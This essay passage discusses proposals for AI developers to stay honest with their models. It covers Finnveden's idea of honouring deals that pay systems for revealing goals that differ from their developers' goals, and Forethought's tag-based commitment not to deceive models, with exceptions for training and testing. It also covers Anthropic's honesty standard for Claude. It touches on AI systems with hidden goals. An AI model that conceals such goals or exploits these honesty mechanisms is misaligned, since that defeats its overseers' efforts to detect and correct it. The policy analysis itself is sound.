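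Finnveden also suggests that companies avoid deceiving AI systems about deals, such as an offer of payment for evidence that a system's goals differ from its developers'. Finnveden admits that this criterion is vague, and tried to replace it with a ban on making a system falsely believe that it will benefit from helping its developers or humanity. But trades that benefit both sides are so common that this ban might rule out many ordinary experiments. Here again, an exact marker is easier to apply than a description of the important cases. As a backup, Finnveden would have companies compensate systems that are harmed by helping them, especially if the systems had been deceived.

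Forethought's draft policy turns the marker into a pair of tags placed around a statement. The company would commit to not intentionally deceiving its systems with anything between the tags, with two exceptions. Text used in initial training may contain the tags next to falsehoods, because a system needs to see realistic discussions of the policy. The company may also test a model with false tagged statements if it can't filter the tags out of what users send to that model and has trained the model not to rely on the tags. Only designated administrators could use the tags, and a compliance officer would review the records and publish a quarterly report. Both exceptions depend on facts that the officer can check, and neither allows an employee to lie because the lie seems important enough.

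The drawback is that everything outside the tags is less certain. Forethought says that systems should not treat a missing tag as significant evidence of deception, and intends the tags for rare occasions when a system might otherwise distrust something important. That seems workable if the system can't demand a tag. But suppose the adviser adopted a similar phrase, and promised that anything it said "on my word" was true. When it told the man in hospital that his brother was alive, he would ask it to say so on its word, and if it refused, he would conclude that his brother was dead. To prevent this, the adviser would have to decide beforehand which subjects it would never use the phrase for, and then refuse to use it on them even when the news was good.

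Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, makes honesty almost an absolute constraint. Claude should basically never tell lies, including white lies, to the people it deals with, or actively deceive them. It may decline to share information. The standard applies only to sincere assertions, so playing a role at a user's request doesn't count as lying.
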